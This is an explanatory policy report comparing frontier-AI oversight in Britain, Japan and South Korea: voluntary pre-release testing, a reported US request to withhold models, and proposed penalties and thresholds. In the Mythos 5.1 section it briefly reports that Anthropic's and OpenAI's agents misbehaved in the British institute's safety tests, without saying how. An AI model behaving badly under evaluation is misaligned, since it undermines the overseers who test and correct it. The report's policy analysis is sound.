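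The institute made that incident public within about a week. It also publishes evaluations of individual models and research on wider trends. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, summarised the institute's finding that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. But the government doesn't publish a full list of the models tested. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

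Britain's reliance on voluntary access makes refusals hard to detect. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the AI Safety Institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release, and the committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

Developers get expert security testing and a chance to fix flaws before customers or attackers find them. They also choose which models to share and when. A developer that dislikes the terms can stop cooperating and still sell in Britain.

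### The bill promised in 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the planned bill would make the companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and move the AI Safety Institute to arm's length from ministers. There was still no bill by December 2025, which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed on "competing priorities".

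Andy Burnham's government did not revive the frontier AI bill after he became prime minister in 2026. Its AI update of 7 September listed no such bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one that month because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats AI posed to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban "superintelligence", but it lacked government support, without which bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

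Ministers have mostly justified their approach as good for growth. Burnham said he wanted a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI development and keeping its use safe. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI capabilities, £500 million of it directly in British firms, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another reason, according to press reports, is a wish to stay aligned with Washington, where President Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. But when reporters asked in October whether British safeguards were futile without American ones, Narayan said that alignment was good but that Britain would go further where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

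Compliance costs do little to support the argument that regulation would hurt growth. A law confined to the few largest developers would cost British companies almost nothing directly, because Britain has no independent developer of that rank. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group. British companies would suffer mainly from reduced access to models if American companies delayed their products or Washington retaliated, both of which are real risks.

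The government's alternative may put more of the formal burden on domestic firms. Narayan has promised "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under that approach, a bank or hospital answers to its own regulator for how it uses a model, while the developer has no obligations to the government. The same problem arose in October 2026 when the government said it would consider incident reporting under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of any incident. She found "no obligation on AI developers" in the plans.

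Businesses disagree about how much regulation would hurt them. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a Commons committee argued in November that safeguards would give small firms the confidence to adopt AI, and calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure does not measure how much of the gain depends on safeguards.

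### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. It left the UK's testing institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a fuller account of the same report, quotes a government source who feared that this was the start of a pattern. Some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for the exclusion. In August, the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

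The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This suggests that Anthropic was not punishing the institute for publicising the misbehaviour of Anthropic's agents a month earlier. OpenAI's model had misbehaved in the same tests, and OpenAI still let the institute examine GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

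Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. It cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

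The official's claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June, and to Astra in September. The US government may have finished its own tests first each time, in which case Britain had lost nothing until Mythos 5.1. Or it may have begun to insist on testing first only later, in which case it had changed the terms and was presenting the change as routine.

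British ministers raised the issue of access with the Americans and the developers over the following weeks. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly in New York and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The day before, The Telegraph had reported that the White House had reversed its request after lobbying by Narayan. Other outlets repeated the claim, including LBC in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

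Narayan confirmed only that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that the government had worked to "retain" its access to models before release. He did not list the other models or say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Testing Argon does not show that the request had ended, because the reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic as its recipients, not Google. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted, so they could not easily announce that it had been restored.

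| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Its director, in a letter to MPs |
| The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Its director and the Cabinet Office |
| The White House asked two developers to withhold new models | Two anonymous sources in Politico and a British official speaking to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody on the record; the timing fits |
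| The institute is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, on the record |
| The White House withdrew its request | The Telegraph; Narayan's speech is consistent with it |
| Narayan's lobbying brought this about | The Telegraph alone |

When reporters asked Narayan whether the agreement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident about the current generation of models.

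### What Britain got from the voluntary arrangement

The arrangement gave Britain early knowledge that Brussels lacked. In spring 2026, while the Commission was still holding talks with Anthropic about Mythos, the institute had already tested the model and warned of "unprecedented" attack capability, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Such early knowledge gives a government time to warn hospitals, for example, about what a model can do to their networks before similar models spread.

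Britain secured voluntary access with little harm to its competitiveness. Developers had no new legal duties, so they had no reason to delay their products in Britain, and British companies had no paperwork to complete. Taxpayers funded the institute's budget, which was the main expense. A poorer country could not easily copy the arrangement, because developers cooperate partly for the expertise that this money buys.

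The institute also gives Britain some standing abroad. Burnham has offered its services to other countries and wants AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In June Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the Lords that Britain should build technologies "that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The institute's testing is useful to Washington, but the September request suggests that American officials can do without it for a while. The request came despite an April 2024 agreement that the British and American institutes would test models jointly and share access to them.

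Parliament has struggled to supervise the arrangement. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and got no answer for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Confidentiality helps the institute obtain sensitive material from developers, but confidentiality and the lack of a published list of tests mean that MPs have to rely on newspapers to learn that access has stopped.

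### Whether a statutory right would have held

Even if Parliament had passed the promised bill and given the institute a right to test every frontier model before its sale in Britain, an American government order forbidding a developer to hand over its model would probably have prevailed. The developer's weights and most of its staff are in the United States, where officials can prosecute it. In June Anthropic disagreed with the directive against its models but still switched them off the same day. A British fine would only have added to the developer's costs, and the developer could have avoided it by leaving the British market.

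The right would not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain. Parliament could write a broader law that applied to unreleased models anywhere, but a British court could do little to enforce it against a company in San Francisco. DeepMind is an exception because much of its work takes place in London.

Yet the White House action Politico reported in September was a request. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which gives the fullest account of Politico's article, the developers had to choose between withholding models from the institute and displeasing the White House. Under a voluntary arrangement that choice is easy, because refusing Britain carries no penalty. If Britain had had a statutory right of access, a developer could have told Washington that it needed the British test to sell its product.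 American officials would then have had to drop the request or issue a formal order, which the developer or its customers could challenge in court.

The second answer is more convincing for ordinary commercial models, because developers want to sell them in Britain. The first is more convincing for models that the US government considers dangerous enough to control, which are unfortunately the ones the institute most needs to see.

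A right backed by a ban on sale would also change who is harmed when Washington delays access. Suppose an American review takes 30 days and a British test takes 21. If both start together, the developer can launch everywhere on day 30. If the British test can start only after the American review ends, American customers get the model on day 30 and British customers on day 51. Today, such a delay deprives the British government of information, but British firms still get the model on time. Under the ban, those firms would get it three weeks after their American competitors. Parliament could avoid this by letting sales begin while the test continued, but that would weaken the right.

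A more modest law could require developers to tell the government when they withhold a model from testing, and why, unless American law forbids the disclosure. Ministers could then plan for a refusal, and MPs would not have to wait for a leak to learn of one, though the law would not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

Some supporters of the present system fear that compulsion would make developers less forthcoming, since a law can more easily force them to provide a model than to be candid about its weak points. To address this, the Commons committee that reported in November proposed a separate regulator that could require independent checks, delay a release or suspend a service, while the institute supplied technical evidence. Developers could then keep cooperating with the institute's testers, and any legal disputes would be with the regulator. But this would only partly reassure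 them, because they would know that what they showed the institute might reach the regulator.

The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards and asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session. When Burnham spoke to senior MPs at the end of November, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The only bill he promised to pass was the cyber security bill. The Budget had allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services.

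## Japan's law without penalties and the move to add them

Like Britain, Japan first relied on voluntary cooperation, but it put the arrangement into a statute. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed on 28 May 2025, lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved. It contains no penalties. On 27 November 2026 a government panel presented a draft amendment that would penalise domestic and foreign providers of advanced AI for withholding information or disobeying a safety order.

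### The Act of 2025 and the reasons for it

The Act created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and provided for a national AI Basic Plan. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article based on Cabinet Office papers, describes the Act's two provisions on companies. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and it can then give the businesses concerned guidance and advice. Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with public policy, and companies face no penalty for ignoring either article.

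The government chose this light form deliberately. 自由民主党's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), a strategy paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), was subtitled "Towards the world's most AI-friendly country". Two government panels then gave the official reasoning for the Act in an interim report, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025). According to the panels' summary, many people in Japan were uneasy about AI, and observers thought the country lagged behind others in developing and using it. The panels recommended public support for research, training, data and computing power. They wanted to handle risks through guidelines and existing laws for each industry, so that financial law, for example, would still govern a bank's use of AI.

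The gap in private AI investment between Japan and the United States supports the claim about development. In *AIの現状と課題*, Watanabe (2025) attributed the low use of AI to organisations that don't see its benefits, fear malfunctions or have few IT specialists because they outsource their software.

Low use of AI worries the government mainly because Japan is short of workers. *ＡＩ政策の現状* (内閣府, 2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides, puts the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo at about 15 million over 30 years. It also cites a forecast that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save working time equal to that of about 12 million workers, which shows how much the government hopes to gain from adoption.

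Japan's low use of AI is a good reason to promote the technology, but it does less to justify a law without fines. Sparing OpenAI from penalties in Japan won't lead a factory with no IT staff to start using AI. If managers hold back because they fear malfunctions, rules that make the models safer might increase use.

### From copyright complaints to cyberattacks

The LDP's case for penalties began with copyright and deepfakes. Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토…딥페이크·저작권 침해 대응 강화*, citing the Yomiuri newspaper, reported that the party's subcommittee on AI wanted sanctions for companies that refuse government requests for reports. Foreign services were producing images that resembled Japanese anime and manga characters without permission, and the subcommittee wanted their providers to explain what data they had trained on and how they prevented such copies. It feared that without penalties like the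 EU's, Japan would find it harder than other countries to get this information.

Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, led the party's work on the proposal. In May 2026, his subcommittee completed 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), which proposes "designing trust" instead of arguing over how strict regulation should be. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos was also growing. Japan's financial regulator set up a working group in May, and the government revised its AI Basic Plan in July.

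On 28 October a Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the Act. Its seven members are three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Akihisa Shiozaki, a Cabinet Office vice-minister, told them that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation could no longer deal with the problem, 日本時事新聞 reported. On 9 November Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan was reviewing the Act and related rules.

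The working group took up the LDP's complaint about unanswered requests but not the one about copyright. It limited the proposed duties to AI that could cause serious disruption through cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or its own unexpected behaviour. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. The new penalties would therefore do little for an anime studio whose characters appear in a foreign image generator.

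### What the November draft would require

The working group published its outline on 18 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The government's AI strategy panel presented a fuller draft nine days later. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which draws on several outlets, providers of high-performance services would have to block answers that help people carry out cyberattacks or make the listed kinds of weapons, and notify the government when they found serious harm or a concrete risk of it. One newspaper reported that providers would also have to check the identity or attributes of people using AI with strong hacking abilities.

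If a provider's safeguards fell short, the government would first recommend a correction. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a good reason, the government would issue an order. The provider would face a penalty only for disobeying the order or refusing to report. The working group calls this an "indirect" penalty because the government would not penalize a company for a weak safeguard itself, even if it helped a hacker.

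| | Act of 2025 | Draft of 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government questions | Companies may decline to answer | Covered providers must answer |
| Safety of advanced models | Guidance and advice | A duty, with recommendations and then orders |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Providers must notify the government |
| Penalty | None | For disobeying an order or refusing to report |

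Much is still undecided. Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about $627,000, but the official draft gives no figure and refers to other Japanese digital laws as a guide. For the reporting deadline, the draft mentions California's 15 days and the 72 hours planned in New York and Illinois as possible models. The panel has not decided whether officials should be able to inspect company premises. If they can, the draft would limit that power and protect trade secrets. Japan's own AI Safety Institute might carry out the technical investigations.

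The government has settled the outline of the amendment, according to a Kyodo report of 29 November relayed by IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). It had planned to complete the overall design by the end of the year, according to a Mainichi report relayed by SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진…위반 시 벌칙 신설*. It still has to work out the details and agree on them with its coalition partners before the 2027 ordinary Diet session, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. It also plans a public consultation, so the duties could still change.

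### Who would bear the cost

The draft would cover a service only if it was highly capable and had enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. The strongest models in wide use are American, so the rules would apply mostly to American laboratories. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that officials appeared to have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Another report also named Google and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

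A fine of the size Nikkei reported would hardly matter to these companies. For a firm with annual revenue of $65 billion, $627,000 is about five minutes' income. The EU's maximum fine for the same firm would be almost $2 billion. But a Japanese start-up with revenue of 1 billion yen would lose a tenth of that revenue. The draft therefore has to rely on large companies' reluctance to defy a formal government order in a country whose ministries and businesses they want as customers. The fine would matter more if it could be imposed for each refusal, but the published proposals don't settle whether it could be.

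The thresholds matter more than the fine to Japanese developers. They would probably have no new duties at first, because none of them has a model near the frontier and the working group is considering an exemption for specialised services whose design makes them less risky. If the government sets a fixed capability threshold, however, a Japanese developer two years behind OpenAI will eventually reach it and take on the same duties with much less revenue. Raising the threshold as the best models improve would prevent this, but it could also exempt models that are still dangerous, such as one capable of attacking a power grid.

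The working group has also looked at the EU's training-compute threshold and at California's, which is ten times higher. One member said Japan should measure capability too, because developers would need less and less computation to reach the same abilities. Measuring capability would catch a dangerous model trained with little computation. But a small developer can estimate its training computation in advance, whereas it may have to pay for tests before it knows how capable its model is.

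The group thinks it reasonable for the original provider to take the safety measures, and it is wary of placing the same duties on a company that merely adds an already regulated model to its own service. A Japanese software firm using Claude would therefore avoid most of the formal burden. It might still have to verify its users' identity, or a stricter filter might block its legitimate security work, as happened to Hugging Face's team in July.

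### The case for caution

Members of the working group, unnamed in the minutes, raised several objections. Some argued that an AI law should not try to address every risk that privacy law or industry rules already cover. Others warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. That risk is greatest for firms near the threshold, since OpenAI can be fairly sure the law covers it and a small translation company can be fairly sure it doesn't.

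The developers disagreed about how strict the rules should be. On 11 November the working group heard from six: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. Anthropic told the group that voluntary measures were not enough. It supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, 日本時事新聞 reported. In return, it wanted every country to accept the same evaluation and report. This would reduce Anthropic's costs and also help Japanese developers that wanted to sell abroad.

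Google asked Japan not to impose duties before a model's release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that caused serious harm in Japan. The first request has some merit, because a pre-release duty could delay products for Japanese users. But if providers reported only actual harm, the government would learn about near misses in Japan and accidents abroad from the press. The November draft goes further than Google wanted and would also require providers to report concrete risks.

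### Guidance when the supplier is abroad

Voluntary guidance depends on a company's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry that issues it. A Japanese telecoms company deals with officials over licences, subsidies and public contracts, so it may answer a request it could legally refuse. A laboratory in San Francisco has fewer such ties and may worry about revealing trade secrets. The domestic company then spends time answering questions that its foreign competitor ignores.

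The working group found that some businesses had declined to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16. It did not name them, so the refusals are good evidence that guidance fails but do not prove that it fails mainly with foreign suppliers. Article 16 also has a gap that affects domestic and foreign companies alike. Some members noted that it applies once someone's rights have been infringed, and questioned whether officials could use it to demand information about a danger that had not yet caused harm.

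SB Intuitions told the group that if the rules did not reach services and servers abroad, the burden would fall on companies taking precautions in Japan. The group agreed that the law should cover foreign services with a certain level of use in the country. Enforcing the law abroad is harder. The government can put pressure on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all took part in the hearing and want to do business in Japan, but a foreign developer with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore a fine. For an open-weight model of unknown origin, officials would have nobody to send an order to, as members of the group also pointed out.

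### Whether competitiveness was a fixed priority

The working group wrote in its outline that Japan did not need to change its policy of strengthening its international competitiveness by promoting AI. The government's other work supports this. On 24 November, three days before the panel presented the draft penalties, the Digital Agency held a meeting, where Shiozaki also spoke, on rewriting laws so that people can use AI more widely. According to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Nhật Bản xây dựng nguyên tắc cải cách AI*, the agency is considering whether AI could do parts of the work that Japanese law reserves for lawyers and tax advisers. Tokyo is loosening rules for AI users while tightening them for the providers of the strongest models.

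The lack of penalties was always less settled than the aim of promoting AI. In February 2024, a year before the panels reported, 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft for the LDP, asked whether frontier models needed legal regulation. Three of its five authors now sit on the working group. AI戦略チーム's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a government paper from that May, considered when binding law might be appropriate and dealt separately with developers of high-risk AI. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take action if necessary.

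Distrust of suppliers explains the penalties for refusing to answer, since a government that received full answers would have little need for such penalties. It explains the safety duties less well, because they respond to what the models can now do, and even a fully cooperative developer could release a model that helps attackers.

Japan is also trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. UA.News' *Japan wants to become the world's third AI power* cites a Kyodo report on a draft economic security policy that calls for AI autonomy and less reliance on individual states or companies. The plan favours investment in models for robots and other machines, where Japan may have an advantage. The concern predates Washington's cut-off of Fable 5, since the LDP's white paper had made "AI sovereignty" one of its themes more than three weeks earlier, on 19 May. The penalties would give the government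 more information about American models but would not assure supply. The proposed duties depend on capability and use in Japan, so they would also apply to a Japanese laboratory that built a model as powerful as Mythos.

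## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the treatment of foreign firms

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act sets duties for sensitive uses of AI, for labelling AI-generated content and for the safety of very large models, and it requires large foreign firms to name a representative in the country. It includes fines, unlike Japan's 2025 AI law, which relies on guidance and has no penalties, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The government also said in January that no existing model and no domestic service fell under the two most demanding sets of duties. Korean companies complain that the law burdens them more than their foreign competitors, while American firms complain that the rules are unclear.

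### Duties for services and developers

According to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), the science ministry modelled the Act on the EU AI Act but made it less strict. The ministry wanted a law quickly, while activist groups and progressive lawmakers wanted strong safeguards. The chairman of parliament's judiciary committee urged members to pass the bill and fix any gaps later by amendment.

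The Korean Act addresses a single category of "AI business operator", whereas the EU's Act separates providers of AI systems from deployers. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) divides these operators into companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using it. The ministry then assigned the duties to one group or the other through a decree and guidelines.

High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten such areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. Operators must manage the system's risks, explain its results, protect users, keep a human in charge and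 document these measures.

The ministry interprets this category narrowly. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the category covers fully automated systems in critical sectors and that the government believes no domestic service qualifies yet, though highly autonomous cars could. The statutory definition doesn't mention full automation. A bank's loan-scoring software appears to be on the statutory list, but the ministry's reading would exclude it if an employee made the final decision. A later minister could adopt a broader reading without going back to parliament.

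The labelling duty affects far more companies. A provider must tell users that a service runs on generative AI and label the output. Images, video or audio that people could mistake for real need a clear notice, while other content may carry an invisible label in its metadata. The duty responds to deepfake abuse. Police recorded 3,411 online sex crimes in the year to October 2025, about 1,200 of them involving deepfakes. According to *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026), penalties apply only to AI providers, including foreign ones with users in Korea, and not to private users, broadcasters or publishers that rely on AI tools.

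| Duty | Who must act | Covered in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users about AI and label its output | Companies that offer AI services | Korean and foreign providers |
| Control the risks of high-impact AI | Developers and companies that offer AI services | No domestic service, in the ministry's view |
| Ensure the safety of very large models | Developers | No model anywhere, in the ministry's view |
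| Name a representative in Korea | Large foreign firms without a Korean base | Google and OpenAI, according to press reports |

Naver and Kakao are the most prominent Korean companies with an interest in these rules. Park notes that Korea is one of the few open economies where American firms don't dominate digital platforms. Naver had about 63% of the search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%, and Kakao has a near-monopoly in messaging. Both companies have to label the output of any generative AI service they offer, just as Google does.

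### The computation threshold

The Act imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with more computation than a threshold set by decree. The draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the same as California's. The president signed the final decree on 21 January, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

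A model must meet conditions beyond computation to fall under the duty. The draft required it to meet criteria that the science minister would publish. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes two further conditions: the model must use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and basic rights.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from the American developer xAI, used about five times the draft threshold for training computation. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were well below it. Yet the ministry said in January 2026, months after Grok 4's release, that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria.

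The ministry may have decided that Grok 4 didn't meet the risk condition, or it may not accept an outside estimate as proof. Either way, the minister's criteria matter more than the published estimate. The January assessment also predates Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities worried the US government in June and which seems more likely to fall under the safety duties.

Korean developers are well below the threshold for now. SK Telecom's entry in the publicly funded model competition has 519 billion parameters. If training used all of them for every token, the model would need about 32 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP:

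10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 519 billion) ≈ 32 trillion tokens

The model would cross the EU's threshold after only 3.2 trillion tokens. If a tenth of its parameters were active at a time, both numbers would be ten times higher. The Korean threshold therefore gives domestic, American and Chinese developers the same additional room to grow before they take on safety duties.

### Which foreign firms need a representative

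The US government's International Trade Administration lists the tests in the decree. A foreign AI company may need a Korean representative if it meets any one of them:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $680 million) in the previous year
- AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (roughly $6.8 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

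A smaller company may also need one if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to correct or suspend its service.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) describes the second test as 10 billion won of sales within Korea, and Cho agrees, but the American summary doesn't limit it to Korean sales. The difference matters to smaller foreign developers. A European start-up with $10 million in worldwide AI revenue and a few hundred Korean customers would meet the threshold only if sales outside Korea counted. Officials expected the requirement to affect only a handful of global companies such as Google and OpenAI, which fits the Korea-only reading better.

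The first test counts worldwide revenue. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft used headquarters' sales, so a very large company could meet the test with hardly any Korean business. However, the duty applies only to operators with no address or place of business in Korea, so a foreign firm that opens an office there avoids it.

The representative can be a company or law firm based in Korea and serves as the regulator's point of contact. The draft's revenue tests followed those in two existing Korean laws, on information networks and personal data. A foreign company that already has a representative under those laws should face only a small additional cost.

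### What a fine of 30 million won can do

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It is the same for every company, so its weight depends entirely on revenue.

| Annual revenue | Maximum fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 300 million won | 10% |
| 1 billion won | 3% |
| 1 trillion won | 0.003% |
| $65 billion | 0.00003% |

An American laboratory with $65 billion in annual revenue would take in enough to cover the fine in about ten seconds. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is nearly 100,000 times as high. For a Korean start-up with annual revenue of 1 billion won, the fine could cancel out a small profit.

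The Korea Herald reported that the ministry would fine only companies that ignored an order to correct the problem. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the same process for the high-impact duties, but *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) describes fines for breaking the labelling rules themselves once the grace period ends. If the Herald is right, a start-up can avoid a fine for an honest mistake by correcting it when ordered to.

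The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which is a much stronger threat. A suspension could put a start-up with one product out of business. Google could survive losing one Korean service, but its Korean users would lose a tool they may depend on, so the ministry would hesitate longer before acting against Google.

### The survey of start-ups

Korean companies most often cite a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, an industry body. It found that 98% had no system for complying with the Act, and nearly half said they were unfamiliar with its details. According to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*, the Alliance's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, said that some companies resented the law and wondered why Korea had to go first.

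The survey's main problem is that the 101 firms may not be representative. Companies that worry about the law may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and the Alliance represents firms that would gain from lighter rules. The sample size matters less, because if the firms were a random selection, the true share without a compliance system would still very probably be above 93%.

The result is also less surprising because the Alliance published its report on 3 December 2025, while the decree was still open for comment. Many companies could reasonably have waited for the final text before spending money on a system, and if the ministry is right that no domestic service is high-impact, most needed only to tell users about the AI and label its output. The survey therefore shows that start-ups were unprepared and uncertain, but it does not measure what compliance costs, how many products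 the law delays or how many firms it drives away.

Uncertainty about whether a system is high-impact can hurt even a company with few duties. Mok points out that the ministry may take 30 days to decide and can extend this by another 30, which he expects to delay some launches. However, Article 33 requires a company to review its own system and lets it ask the ministry for confirmation if necessary, so a confident developer can launch without asking. A developer whose investors or customers insist on an official answer could lose two months, a long time for a firm with little cash.

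### Korean and American complaints

Mok reports that Korean companies think the law will burden them disproportionately compared with foreign ones. The text of the Act gives limited support to this complaint, because it also covers foreign providers with Korean users, but the complaint is stronger on enforcement. For example, a Seoul start-up and a foreign competitor might each have 300,000 daily users in Korea and AI revenue of 5 billion won. Both must label their output, but the foreign firm is below the thresholds that would require it to appoint a Korean representative. The ministry can call the Seoul firm in for a meeting, while the foreign firm may have no staff or assets in the country. The thresholds save small foreign firms money but leave the ministry with less power over them.

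The labelling duty also falls more heavily on Korean firms, because many of them sell applications rather than models. Under the ministry's rules, the company that offers a service must label its output. A Korean start-up that builds an app on an American model must therefore label the app's output, while the American developer must do so only for its own services. This division is sensible, since the start-up controls what its customers see.

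Park argues that the ministry's rules also favour large customers over their suppliers. They require AI companies to protect "users", a term that can include businesses that buy a system and run it themselves. If a start-up sold a high-impact hiring tool to a conglomerate, it would have to protect the conglomerate, even though the conglomerate would decide how to use the tool. Rejected applicants are not users, so they would get much less protection. Park led the drafting of a proposal to amend the Act, so he has a stake in the matter, but his argument shows how a start-up could have reason to complain even without foreign competitors.

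American firms have objected mainly to vagueness. In October 2025, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents firms including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, asked the ministry to clarify which duties fall on developers and which on deployers, and not to require outside certification. BSA (2025) wrote again in December that its concerns remained. The trade association CCIA (2025) separately called the term for AI operators too broad and asked that "user" mean the person who finally receives the product. The American associations and Park largely agree on these points.

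CCIA's opening list of serious concerns covers transparency, the scope of high-impact AI, impact assessments and procedure. The rules in these areas apply to companies regardless of nationality, but the duty to name a representative applies only to foreign companies, and in practice to American ones. This discrimination is mild, because the duty is meant to give the regulator someone to contact, which a domestic firm already provides.

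Park writes that Seoul considered American firms' views carefully because of the US alliance, a possible dispute over trade barriers and Korea's need for continued access to the firms' technology. Mok, a commentator, predicted that the Act would not please the US government, which was promoting American AI abroad while negotiating tariffs with Korea. The US government's trade agency describes the tests neutrally and notes the ministry's policy of "minimum regulation".

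### The grace period and support for industry

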